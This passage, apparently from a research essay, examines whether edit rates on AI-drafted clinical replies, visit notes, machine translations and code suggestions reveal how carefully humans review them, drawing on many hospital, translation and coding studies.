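| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 4.15% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 1.15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |

Between the first row and the third, edits fall by almost seven-eighths. Patients are no safer, but the hospital saves eight minutes per draft. Although the catch rate also drops from 92% to 58%, the fall in edits isn't a sign of negligence, because in this model the reviewer is responding sensibly to better drafts.

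A reviewer who trusts the drafts too much can have the same edit rate as one who judges them accurately. Suppose 10% of drafts are faulty but the reviewer believes only 1% are. The reviewer checks for less than a minute, repairs 1.5% of drafts and lets errors through in 8.5%. A reviewer with an accurate belief would also repair 1.5% if about 2.4% of drafts were faulty, but would let errors through in only 0.85%. By Lijo's calculation, this much overconfidence saves about 12 minutes of measured time per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once someone has dealt with the extra errors.

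These results assume that each draft has at most one error that matters and that every repair works. They also assume that the reviewer decides in advance how long to check, knows the draft error rate, and counts the time later lost to an error, even if somebody else loses it. This last assumption seems doubtful for a busy clinician. If the clinician acted as though an escaped error wasted one hour instead of ten, the threshold would rise from 0.85% to 10%, and checking drafts with a 10% error rate would no longer seem worth the time.

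The constant escape rate also depends on the exact shape of the detection curve. With other curves Lijo tried, the escape rate drifted as the drafts improved. If reviewers stop at the first error they find, the rate rises from 0.60% when 30% of drafts are faulty to 0.84% when 2% are. The prediction that people who trust the drafts too much will work faster and miss more errors is more robust, because it does not require a particular curve.

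Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, with no human participants. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs containing nine figures from company filings, some with one planted error. It could look up the lines of the filings one at a time, and its instructions were to count each lookup as 3 minutes and an escaped error as 10 hours. When Lijo told it the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of the 120 reviews it looked up either nothing or all nine lines. The model predicts a gradual increase in checking. Looking up all nine lines always exposed the planted error, so the experiment could not test whether the escape rate stays constant as drafts improve.

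In the test of misplaced trust, 30% of the briefs were faulty, but Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up about seven fewer lines on average and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, so it repaired 7.5%. A reviewer who checked every line of better briefs, with errors in 7.5% of them, would have made the same number of repairs and let nothing through.

Some human evidence suggests that time matters. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the planted defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Part of the difference may be time spent making the repair. But participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing in successful attempts (62% against 43%), while the rates of keystrokes and deletions did not distinguish success from failure.

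There is less evidence for the assumption that reviewers know how often the drafts are wrong. Schlicker and colleagues told their participants that the AI system had been 96% accurate in testing, then lowered its accuracy in steps from 90% to zero over 40 recordings. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned that it had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed.

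## What do clinicians' edit rates on AI-drafted replies and notes show?

When a patient sends a question through a clinic's online portal, the AI system drafts a reply using the question and parts of the patient's record. The clinician sees the question and the draft together, and clicks one button to start from the draft or another to start from a blank reply.

A clinician's choice to start from a draft or ignore it affects the edit rate, because ignored drafts are never edited. If a hospital calculates the rate only from drafts that clinicians started from, it will leave out some of the worst drafts.

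### Drafts that nobody edits

Suppose 20 of 100 drafts contain an error that matters. A careful clinician notices 15 of them and writes those replies from scratch, then uses the other 85 drafts, changing only the greeting in four. A careless clinician uses all 100 drafts, changing only the greeting in five. The careful clinician edits 4.7% of the drafts used and the careless one edits 5%, but the careful clinician sends five errors to patients and the careless one sends 20. If the hospital counted rejected drafts as edited, the careful clinician's share would be 19%.

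Counting every blank reply as a caught error would overstate how many errors clinicians catch, though, because some prefer to write their own answers and may hardly look at the draft.

The Dutch hospital study *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covered 919 replies that 100 clinicians sent between March and June 2024. The clinicians started 529 replies (58%) from the AI draft and 390 from a blank reply. Only 227 replies kept at least 10% of the draft's text. These made up 43% of the replies started from a draft and about a quarter of all replies.

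Within those 227 replies, the median overlap with the draft was 86%. Clinicians had rejected or largely rewritten most of the drafts, so that figure alone would wrongly imply that the drafts needed little work.

The 10% cut-off, which was applied to a measure of matching words called BLEU-1, may also miss replies that clinicians based on the draft. By ROUGE-1, another measure of word overlap, the 302 replies below the cut-off still had a median overlap of 58% with the draft, against 16% for replies that clinicians had started from blank. The 302 replies had a median of 37 words and their drafts had 50, so some may have been shortened drafts. The study's figure for "words adjusted" compares only the lengths of the two texts, so a clinician could replace every word of a draft and still score zero by using the same number of words.

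Selection can also distort comparisons between departments. This table shows six of the specialties. The last column combines the other two columns to account for rejected drafts.

| Specialty | Replies started from the draft | Of those, replies that kept at least 10% of it | All replies that kept at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology | 95% | 63% | 60% |
| Otolaryngology | 93% | 43% | 40% |
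| Nephrology | 44% | 67% | 29% |
| Rheumatology and immunology | 50% | 32% | 16% |
| Gastroenterology | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Oncology | 21% | 53% | 11% |

Oncologists and neurologists look fairly similar in how often they used a substantial part of the draft when only the drafts they started from are counted, but across all replies neurologists were more than five times as likely to do so. The oncology figures come from only 70 replies, but the comparison shows how much the choice of denominator can matter.

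Clinicians who started from a blank reply did so after a median of 34 seconds, compared with 53 seconds for those who used the draft. Those 34 seconds included reading the patient's message. Some clinicians may have seen immediately that the draft was useless, and others may not have read it. The times alone don't distinguish these cases, so rejecting a draft is only weak evidence that a clinician checked it.

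### The first American deployments

Hospitals in the United States began trying AI drafting tools in 2023, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4, and clinicians did not use most of the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including several of live deployments. In one, clinicians used 12% of 21,323 drafts. In another, 162 clinicians used 20% on average, close to the 19.4% in the New York study of audit logs.

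A third deployment had a usage rate of 17.5%, and clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with few or no changes. If both percentages are shares of all drafts, about 15% of the used drafts had few or no changes. A hospital could therefore report its lightly edited share as either 2.6% or 15%, depending on whether it counted unused drafts. The later scoping review by Guo and colleagues also found low adoption in live pilots and an almost universal need for edits.

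*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* tested how access to drafts affected reading and writing time at the University of California, San Diego. In the study, 25 physicians got access immediately and another 27 got it three weeks later, with 70 colleagues as an outside comparison. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts was associated with a 21.8% increase in reading time and a 17.9% increase in reply length. Writing time did not change significantly.

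Physicians may have spent longer reading because they were checking the drafts, or only because they had more text to read. Two of the published examples do show physicians checking the draft. In the reply about knee and elbow pain, the physician kept only the first sentence and explained why an X-ray was unlikely to help. In the other, the draft offered to prescribe a new dose of a drug, and the physician kept the friendly remarks about the patient's holiday but questioned whether the dose was too high.

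### Acceptable drafts and preferred replies

A clinician can find a draft acceptable and still think they would have written it differently. Two studies that measured these two judgments separately got very different results.

In a simulation published in 2024, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, asked six radiation oncologists to answer questions from 100 imaginary cancer patients. The oncologists then reviewed and edited GPT-4's answers to the same questions without knowing who had written them. They judged 58.3% of the answers fit to send without editing, and 7.1% a possible risk to the patient if sent unedited, including 0.6% that could lead to death. These risky answers usually didn't tell the patient urgently enough to seek care.

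A reviewer who edited only the drafts that needed it would edit about 42% of drafts like these. If the oncologists judged all the risky drafts unfit to send, only about one in six of those edits would remove a risk to the patient.

The drafts look much worse in the Dartmouth study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care clinicians at a rural American health system, but they used about 144,000 of these to train AI models and tested the drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages.

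Their method takes a reply that a clinician wrote without seeing the draft and estimates how much work it would take to turn the draft into that reply. An AI model goes through the clinician's sentences and looks for matching content in the draft. Anything without a match counts as text to add, and whatever is left over in the draft counts as text to delete. The score then combines two fractions:

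precision = matching content ÷ all content in the draft

recall = matching content ÷ all content in the clinician's reply

edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a draft has eight sentences and the clinician's reply has four, two of which match the draft, precision is 25%, recall is 50% and the edit-F1 is 33%. The researchers interpret this as a 33% reduction in editing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model they tested, scored 26% on the set of 100 partly synthetic messages.

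Clinicians' own replies also scored low. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, the score was 24%. The experts often disagreed about what a reply should contain, such as whether to tell patients what to do if their symptoms got worse. Some thought this advice burdened patients more than it helped them.

Seegmiller and colleagues are measuring workload, as Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, says in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*. Clinicians did not review the drafts in this comparison, so they had no chance to miss an error. The method assumes that clinicians would remove any errors or harmless sentences that are not in their own replies.

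The method probably overestimates real editing as well. At Mass General Brigham, the oncologists' edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies they wrote themselves. People who start from a draft seem to accept much that they would not have written. Some of this is sensible, since the oncologists often kept useful educational material, but errors could survive in the same way.

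### How much of a visit note changes

Clinicians seem to keep more of the text in AI-drafted visit notes than in AI-drafted replies. In the Davis pilot, the median edit rate for notes was 9.0% of the words, although averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Of the 960 notes with data, 935 came from family practice and internal medicine, and none came from dermatology, obstetrics and gynaecology, or endocrinology.

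A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) uses the 14.9% of notes that physicians at Davis left unedited to illustrate the temptation to stop checking. The pilot gives little support for this interpretation. Physicians had no concerns about most of the notes they rated, so the unedited notes may all have needed no changes, though some may have gone unread.

Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) did a larger study of the same kind of software at the University of California, Irvine. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, they compared the draft and final versions of 71,173 note sections by 241 clinicians. They counted everyday medical phrases, such as "high blood pressure", and professional ones, such as "hypertension". Both counts were more than a quarter lower in the final versions, which suggests that the clinicians were mostly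 cutting text.

In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, emergency doctors did the opposite, adding a median of 50 words to each note and deleting a median of zero. An edit rate would not show that their drafts were too short while the other group's were too long.

In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025. Of the 141 who used an AI scribe, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. When asked how much of the documentation they corrected, 41% said nearly all and 16% said a tenth or less.

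The survey doesn't show that the 16% are careless, because the answers come from separate questions and doctors who correct very little may be the ones whose notes contain few errors. The 41% probably include many who rewrite notes for reasons other than errors. The survey also depends on what doctors notice and remember, so a doctor who reads notes badly will find few errors and may honestly report that the software is accurate.

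### Why do physicians differ so much?

At Davis, the share of words that physicians changed varied about 36-fold from the lightest editor to the heaviest. Differences in specialty, personal style, draft quality and diligence could all contribute.

Specialty explains some of the variation, but how much is unclear. Family practice and internal medicine had similar medians at Davis, 8.3% and 9.5%, while individual notes in internal medicine ranged from 0% to 100%. At Irvine, the median clinician removed 7 everyday medical phrases per section in medical specialties, 10 in primary care and 13 in surgery. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.083), and Cho and colleagues conclude that specialty norms do not drive editing habits. That conclusion seems too strong for a p-value so close to the usual threshold of 0.05, especially since the three groups are so broad. The Dutch specialties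 differed much more, but each had only about seven clinicians on average, so a few people's habits could explain a department's figure.

Edit rates also depend on which parts of the note a clinician uses the scribe for. At Irvine, clinicians removed an average of 14 everyday phrases from sections on the patient's history and fewer than two from sections on the physical examination. A clinician in any specialty who used the scribe mainly for examinations would therefore appear to edit little.

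There is better evidence for personal preference. Seegmiller and colleagues had three experts answer each of 40 messages, and replies to the same message had little content in common, which differences between patients can't explain. Some of the variation is style and some is clinical judgement. The interviews in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* also suggest that preferences differ, since some doctors wanted bullet points and others carefully qualified every diagnosis to protect themselves legally.

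Draft quality affects editing too. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, tested this with summaries of 100 hospital stays. Each stay had one summary by the patient's own physicians and one by an AI system. Ten resident doctors had three minutes to edit each summary, without knowing who had written it. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. The same residents edited both kinds, so differences in personal style or specialty can't explain the gap.

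Small and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that the AI summaries were better. But after editing, the AI summaries had slightly more mistakes than the physicians' summaries. Senior doctors compared each pair for invented or mistaken statements and saw no difference in 64.5% of their evaluations. They preferred the physicians' version in 26% and the AI version in 9.5%. They did not rate the unedited texts, so it is unclear whether the AI summaries started with more errors or the residents missed more of them. The senior doctors found the AI summaries more complete, and the overall ratings were about equal.

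The choice of software can also affect what clinicians change. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared how often clinicians made statements in AI drafts more or less certain, and found significant differences between vendors.

But draft quality can't explain all of the editing. The otolaryngologists at Davis gave a perfect score to all 26 notes they rated, yet in the vendor's data they changed a median of 34.4% of the words, about four times the figure for family practice. There were only three of these doctors, and the vendor had data for just 21 of their notes, so the exact figure means little. Still, it shows that doctors can edit heavily even when they see nothing wrong with the drafts.

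A draft can look poor partly because the clinician left information unsaid during the visit. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to analyse edits to the assessment and plan in 30,000 visits across more than 50 specialties. It estimates that over 45% of the edited notes had at least one edit that was not supported by the software's input. The clinician may have known about a test result or a conversation that was missing from that input. A doctor who describes each finding aloud would probably need to add less afterwards than an equally careful colleague who works in silence.

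Diligence is the remaining possible explanation, but the data cannot isolate it. At Irvine, Cho and colleagues sorted 207 clinicians by how much they edited and classed 175 as moderate editors and 28 as heavy ones. The other four made no measurable change in any section, which makes them the most suspicious group, since they may have been signing notes unread. However, the measure counts medical vocabulary, so a clinician who corrected only numbers could also show no change. Cho and colleagues suggest that individual style and tolerance of risk explain the differences between clinicians, but they did not measure either.

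Even the lowest average at Davis, 1.9%, could still reflect careful review. In a 300-word note, that is about six words, enough to correct a dose and a diagnosis. The physician who averaged 69.3% may have been the most careful in the pilot, or may have disliked the software's prose.

### The same physicians over time

Following the same physicians over time removes many of these differences, because a physician's specialty and basic preferences change slowly. If a physician's edit rate falls over a year, the likely causes are better drafts, more skill with the software and less checking.

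Early studies were too short to show much. In San Diego, the physicians who received drafts immediately spent a median of 26 seconds reading each message before they had drafts, and 31 seconds in both the first three weeks and the next three, so they were not reading any faster after six weeks. In one of the deployments that Hu and colleagues reviewed, use of the drafts rose from 17.5% to 35.8% at follow-up, but 17 nurses had joined the original 27 physicians and may account for the increase.

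The best evidence is from *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026), a study of 1,868 physicians in a large American health network as it introduced an AI scribe. Physicians accepted about 80% to 90% of the AI text unchanged, and the share rose with experience. Compared with their first month, they were also more likely to keep the note at all, by about 5 percentage points after two to five months and 12 points after six to twelve months.

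Selection is a problem here too, because the acceptance figures cover only the AI notes that physicians kept, which came from 29% of their recorded sessions. If physicians had been discarding the worst drafts, the average share of text accepted should have fallen as they kept more drafts. It rose, so something else probably changed as well.

Aslim and colleagues suggest that physicians learned to structure their conversations so that the scribe produced better notes. Over time, physicians recorded more audio per note and rated the notes slightly higher, which fits this explanation. But the same pattern would appear if they had come to trust the scribe and stopped reading closely. The vendor also releases new models after blind comparisons with the old ones, so the drafts may have improved.

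Because the scribe was introduced gradually, some of these causes can be separated. In any given month, some physicians were new to the software and others had used it for a year, but most were probably using the same model. If the experienced physicians still edited less, better software would not be the reason. This comparison could not distinguish skill from complacency, though, because both grow with experience. That would require checking a sample of signed notes against the recordings, which this network keeps for only 30 days.

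## Do translators who edit more leave fewer errors?

Researchers can measure both how much a translator changed and how many errors remained, because the source text stays on file. A second expert can compare it with the finished translation at any time and correct whatever the translator missed. A signed clinical note is harder to check later, because the checker has to know what the patient and doctor said, and the recording may be gone within a month.

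Besides the edit rate, researchers usually measure the distance between the post-edited version and a second expert's version, which shows how much correction the text still needed. Some of that correction will be a matter of taste, so in many studies annotators instead mark individual errors and grade their severity.

The second expert can also be too trusting. Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research* describes an experiment in which reviewers did not make significantly more changes to raw machine translations than to translations that people had already post-edited. Tamchyna, one of the researchers, suspects that the reviewers expected the texts to be correct. Counts of remaining errors are therefore likely too low.

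### One translator, one file

The simplest comparison looks at one translator's work on a single job. Picinini and Ueffing made this comparison at eBay in *A detailed investigation of Bias Errors in Post-editing of MT output* (2017), using about 15,000 words of product descriptions in 713 segments (mostly sentences). A statistical system from Microsoft, of a type that neural systems have since replaced, translated the descriptions from English into Portuguese. One translator post-edited the output, and another language expert corrected the result to make a reference version.

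The post-editor had accepted 270 machine errors, about 18 per 1,000 words. The researchers' rule of thumb is that a high-quality translation has at most two errors of any kind per 1,000 words. Some of the accepted errors read well, such as "parent and child" translated as "father and son".

The table gives the word error rates for segments with and without an accepted machine error.

| | Segments with an accepted error | Other segments |
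|---|---|---|
| Changes by the post-editor | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Further changes by the second expert | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The gap in the second row results partly from how the groups were defined, because a segment was placed in the first group only if the second expert had corrected something in it. The first row is more informative. The post-editor had changed less in the segments where errors survived, even though those segments probably needed more work. Adding the two rows gives a rough estimate of how much editing each group needed. By that estimate, the post-editor made about half of the changes in the first group and three-quarters in the second.

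A difference of 0.05 between averages is too small to identify individual segments with missed errors, but it may be enough to notice when someone stops working properly. The same file contains the best direct evidence for using edit rates this way.

Picinini and Ueffing wanted to study errors that the post-editor had seen and accepted, so they first had to find any passages that the post-editor had skipped or rushed. They calculated a word error rate for each segment and then averaged it over the latest 30:

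rolling average at segment n = (sum of the rates for segments n − 29 to n) ÷ 30

One unedited segment hardly moves this average, since many segments need no changes. But if a post-editor who normally changes 25% of the words skips ten segments in a row, the average drops to about 17%.

The chart had two low stretches, one around segment 221 and the other around segment 441. The researchers inspected both and confirmed that the one around segment 441 contained segments the post-editor had not properly edited. They confirmed no such lapse in the other. They also plotted the share of the latest 30 segments with no edits and the share with a word error rate below 4%. Both shares were highest around segment 441.

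The alarm probably worked because the person, the translation system and the type of text stayed the same throughout, so the draft error rate and the needless edit rate were less likely to shift suddenly.

One false alarm out of two is quite acceptable when checking it only means rereading a few dozen sentences. However, this is a single file, and the researchers designed the rolling charts after they had already found the missing work using a simpler chart. It is unknown how often the method would miss a lapse or raise a false alarm in other files.

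The rolling-average alarm can help find someone who has stopped editing, but it is much less likely to find someone who edits steadily and misses errors. Picinini and Ueffing tried to exclude skipped and rushed passages from their count of accepted errors, so most of the 270 presumably come from parts of the file where the post-editor was working normally.

### The same drafts, different people

Comparisons between people are fairest when everyone edits the same drafts. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared two groups correcting French translations of research abstracts about language technology. One group had 16 researchers from that field, and the other had four people with a background in translation or linguistics, whom the study calls translators. Three commercial neural systems produced the drafts.

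For each system, the researchers' edit rate (HTER) was roughly double the translators'. The researchers' rate ranged from 13.8% to 24.4% across systems, and the translators' ranged from 7.1% to 10.6%. Annotators then examined 24 drafts that both groups had edited.

| Outcome | Researchers | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Machine error repaired | 255 | 194 |
| Machine error left alone | 68 | 131 |
| Machine error changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
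| Correct text changed to other correct text | 99 | 49 |
| Correct text changed into an error | 33 | 26 |

The researchers corrected 72% of the machine errors, and the translators corrected 54%. The researchers also made more changes to text that was already correct, some of which made it worse, but they still finished with 131 errors, compared with the translators' 190. In this comparison, the translators' low edit rate was a valid warning that they were leaving more errors.

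The warning would not have meant that the translators were lazy, though. Minder and colleagues suggest that they may have lacked the specialist knowledge to recognise some errors, or may have followed the professional convention of making only necessary changes. The study had encouraged the researchers to edit translations of their own papers, so they often knew exactly what a sentence should mean. The translator group was also very small, and one translator was responsible for all the errors in the most severe category.

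An older experiment found a similar pattern among professionals. In *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity* (2016), Sanchez-Torron and Koehn had nine translators edit Spanish machine translations of four English news texts. The drafts came from nine statistical systems of varying quality, made by repeatedly halving the training data. Every translator edited every sentence once and received about the same amount of text from each system, so differences in draft quality should largely cancel out.

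The researchers scored each finished sentence for errors and counted it as a failure if it scored below 95%. The two translators who edited least, with HTERs of 34% and 37%, had failure rates of 20% and 18%. The two who edited most, at 54% and 51%, had failure rates of about 13% and 14%. But the translator with the lowest failure rate, 7%, had an HTER of 45%, close to the middle. The differences in quality between translators were not statistically significant.

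The two translators who edited least held professional certificates in post-editing, and none of the others did. Their training may have taught them to leave acceptable wording alone, in which case they edited less partly because they were following instructions.

### Working styles

An edit rate can also leave out much of a translator's work. The slowest of the same nine translators had a fairly low HTER of 39%, but left the editing program more than 100 times per text on average, probably to look things up online. This translator's failure rate was 14%, close to the average. Two others had almost the same HTER, about 50%, but one made more than twice as many insertions and deletions as the other. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn attribute this to repeated rewriting before the translator settled on a final version.

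Koehn and Germann (2014), in *The Impact of Machine Translation Quality on Human Post-editing*, found large differences in editing style among four bilingual volunteers with no professional translation experience. The volunteers post-edited German translations of 500 sentences from news stories, produced by four machine translation systems of that period. The slowest volunteer took more than three times as long per word as the fastest, whereas output from the slowest system to edit took only about 20% longer than output from the others.

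Edit rates varied less and did not follow speed closely. Two volunteers had HTERs of 37.7% and 37.5%, but one took nearly twice as long as the other. The slower volunteer cut and pasted far more text and spent much longer in pauses of more than six seconds. This volunteer had felt unwell and found the idioms and cultural references difficult.

Koehn and Germann did not count the errors that remained, so their results can't show whether those pauses were careful thought or whether the quicker volunteer was careless.

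### When the drafts differ

In Sanchez-Torron and Koehn's experiment, the relationship between editing and errors reverses when translation systems are compared. Translators edited the worst system's drafts the most, with an HTER of 50% against 41% for the best system. The finished translations were still the lowest in quality, and 24% of their sentences failed, against 11% for the best system.

In the published figures, the correlation between HTER and the failure rate is about −0.60 across the nine translators and about +0.57 across the nine systems. Each correlation is based on only nine points and could be due to chance, and the one across systems disappears if the worst system is left out. But there is a simple reason to expect opposite signs.

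Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error, reviewers fix 80% of those errors, and they make needless edits to 5% of the other drafts. They edit 12.5% of all drafts and let errors through in 2%. The share with an escaped error can double to 4% in two ways:

- The drafts get worse, so that 20% contain an error. The edited share rises to 20%.
- The reviewers get worse and fix only 60% of the errors. The edited share falls to 10.5%.

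An agency that watched only for falling edit rates would miss the first problem. Reviewers would be as careful as before but would appear to be working harder, and the extra errors would reach customers.

Better drafts can also lower both the edit rate and the number of remaining errors, even if reviewers catch a smaller proportion of the errors. Yamada's *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (2019) compared two groups of Japanese students who had edited Google translations of the same English text. The first group edited the output of a statistical system in 2014, and the second edited the output of its neural successor in 2017.

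| | Statistical draft | Neural draft |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Amount of editing (0 to 1) | 0.247 | 0.210 |
| Major errors corrected | 77.7% | 68% |
| Major errors remaining, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |

When editing fell, the students caught a smaller share of the errors, but the final text was better. They may have been just as careful. Yamada suggests that the neural system's errors were harder to notice because they were more like those a person would make, and the two groups reported about the same effort. The groups were made up of different students, 43 in the first and 28 in the second, so differences in ability could also explain some of the change.

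### What highlights do to editing

The review screen can change edit rates even when the drafts stay the same. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested this with 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. Six edited the texts in advance, giving the researchers a record of the words several people would change. Another 24 did the main task, and the other 12 marked errors in a sample of the results.

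The main task had 325 segments from biomedical abstracts and social media posts, translated by an open neural model called NLLB. There were four conditions, with three translators per condition in each language. One group saw plain drafts. The other three saw coloured highlights on words that might be wrong, and each group's highlights came from a different source:

- the words that at least two of the three earlier translators had changed;
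- a quality-estimation model, which is software trained to predict where a translation is wrong;
- the translation model's own uncertainty about its words.

The researchers first timed the translators on similar documents, then spread the faster and slower translators evenly across the conditions. They reported how much of the text each group edited and how many major errors remained in a sample of 148 segments.

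| Condition | Italian: share of text edited | Italian: major errors left | Dutch: share of text edited | Dutch: major errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 0.05 | 19 | 0.14 | 24 |
| Earlier translators' edits | 0.12 | 6 | 0.10 | 32 |
| Quality-estimation model | 0.16 | 28 | 0.09 | 30 |
| Translation model's uncertainty | 0.13 | 42 | 0.11 | 18 |
| Draft before editing | | 55 | | 39 |

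Highlights more than doubled the amount of editing in Italian and reduced it in Dutch. Sarti and colleagues suspect that cultural factors contributed, but they did not test this.

In Italian, the edit rate was almost useless as a guide to remaining errors. Two of the groups had edit rates of 0.12 and 0.13, but one left an average of 6 major errors and the other 42. In Dutch, the two groups that edited least left the most major errors, but the group that edited most did not leave the fewest. Each figure is an average for only three translators, so one unusually careful or careless person could have changed the pattern.

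In the Dutch results, translators who saw highlights based on earlier edits changed about 26% of the highlighted text and 6% of everything else. Those without highlights changed 28% of the same passages and 11% of everything else. The highlights seem to have reduced editing in the unmarked text without increasing it in the marked text. Some of the missing edits may have been needless rewording, but others may have corrected errors that the highlights missed.

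The researchers also tested thoroughness by planting 13 errors in the drafts in each language, including swapped numbers and wrong acronyms. Translators edited 44% of these seeded errors without highlights and 60% to 63% with highlights. Sarti and colleagues describe this as a gain of 16–20%, meaning percentage points.

Even so, annotators' quality scores for whole segments differed little between the conditions. A few serious errors can barely change an average like that, or an edit rate. One seeded error turned "no significant differences" into "significant differences" in a medical abstract. Three of the six translators without highlights edited it, but only seven of the 18 with highlights did, although it was highlighted for 15 of them.

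### Comparing teams and interfaces

In the condition without highlights, the Italian translators changed 5% of the text and reduced major errors by 65% from the drafts, while the Dutch translators changed 14% and reduced them by 38%. Both teams had the same source documents, software and instructions. The comparison is rough because different people marked the errors in each language, but it gives an agency no reason to treat the Italians' lower edit rate as a sign of carelessness.

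If the agency then turned on highlights, the Italian edit rate would more than double and the Dutch rate would fall by about a third. A manager who used the edit rate to measure vigilance would conclude that highlights had made the Italian team much more careful and the Dutch team much less careful. An alarm like the one at eBay would need a new baseline after any such change to the screen.

Comparisons within a team have problems too. The Dutch translators whom Sarti and colleagues had classed as fast edited 3% of the biomedical text, while the others edited 11% or 12%. But the researchers found no clear relationship between translators' speed and how much they improved the text, so the low edit rate doesn't show that the fast translators were cutting corners. They also found that the decision to leave a segment unedited depended heavily on the individual translator. The unedited share is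 therefore better for comparing translators with their own past work than with one another.

### Translations by language models

Studies of how people edit translations by large language models are still small, but they suggest that professionals continue to miss serious errors. In *Smarter edits?*, van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) asked eight experienced translators to post-edit Dutch translations of news and biomedical texts. Each of the eight texts was about 200 words long and contained two seeded critical errors. Every translator worked on two texts in each of four conditions, so the study could compare each person's work across conditions.

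Without highlights, the translators fixed 62.5% of the seeded errors. They fixed 90.6% with either of two kinds of highlights, and 84.4% when the highlights came with suggested corrections. These figures probably exaggerate the benefit, because the software missed five or six of the 16 seeded errors, depending on the method, and the researchers highlighted those by hand.

The overall quality of the finished texts did not differ significantly between the conditions, and an edit rate would probably not have revealed the improvement either. Going from 62.5% to 90.6% means fixing about one more error in every two texts. If each repair changes one or two words, this adds less than one percentage point to the edit rate. Personal habits made a far larger difference, as translators accepted between 27% and 77% of the suggested corrections.

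The translators' own answers were not reliable on this question. Five of the eight said highlights did not affect whether they spotted errors, and most of the translators in Sarti and colleagues' experiment said much the same.

A classroom study shows especially clearly how ambiguous an unedited draft is. In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (Mihalache and Varela Salinas, 2026), 20 students used ChatGPT-4.5 to translate a short German news item about inflation into Spanish and then corrected the result. Of the 67 ChatGPT errors the researchers identified, the students repaired 37, left 23 in place and replaced seven with different errors. They also changed a good deal of text that was already correct.

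All 67 errors were in the work of 12 students. The researchers recorded no errors, corrected or uncorrected, for the other eight. Mihalache and Varela Salinas suggest that these eight could serve as good examples for the rest of the class. They also acknowledge that, because they did not interview these students, they cannot tell whether the students confidently judged that no changes were necessary, accepted the text because it read well, or did not really engage with the task.

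If the records are complete, all eight students must have received drafts with no errors. That would be surprising, because everyone used the same prompt and the other 12 drafts averaged between five and six errors.

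## Does accepting AI code unchanged mean that nobody checked it?

Unlike a translation or a clinical note, code can be run by its reviewer. A programmer who tests an AI-written function on a few well-chosen inputs and gets the right answers has good evidence that it works, even if they change nothing. The edit record would look the same if they had accepted the function without reading it.

Besides edits, coding tools can log when someone accepts a suggestion and how long it stays in the code, and shared projects also keep reviewers' comments. But many of these records were first used to measure how useful a tool was, and they are weaker evidence of checking than they seem.

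### Acceptance and persistence

The early AI coding assistants completed code at the cursor. GitHub Copilot, released in 2021 by a company that hosts programmers' shared projects, showed each suggestion in grey. The programmer pressed Tab to accept it or kept typing to reject it. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, defined the basic measure:

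acceptance rate = suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown

In GitHub's data from early 2022, programmers accepted 27% of Copilot's suggestions. Since accepting one takes a single keystroke, GitHub also tracked whether programmers later changed the suggestions they had accepted. The persistence rate was the share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after a set time. A looser measure, fuzzy persistence, also counted suggestions with small changes, meaning an edit distance under 33%. The table gives the averages for about 2,000 users.

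| Time since acceptance | Unchanged | Unchanged or slightly changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

On average, programmers changed or deleted more than a third of accepted suggestions within half a minute. An acceptance rate doesn't count these edits, and fuzzy persistence misses some of the most important corrections because they are small. Changing "<=" to "<" in an accepted suggestion of average length, about 53 characters, alters less than 2% of it, but could determine whether a timetable treats back-to-back classes as overlapping.

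GitHub studied which measure best matched how productive programmers felt. Acceptance rate had a correlation of 0.24 with their survey answers, and no persistence rate did better than 0.07. Ziegler and colleagues propose that a suggestion can be a useful starting point even if it needs changes. They did not measure whether the accepted code was correct, and they give the hypothetical example of someone with a faulty Tab key who accepts 80% of suggestions by accident.

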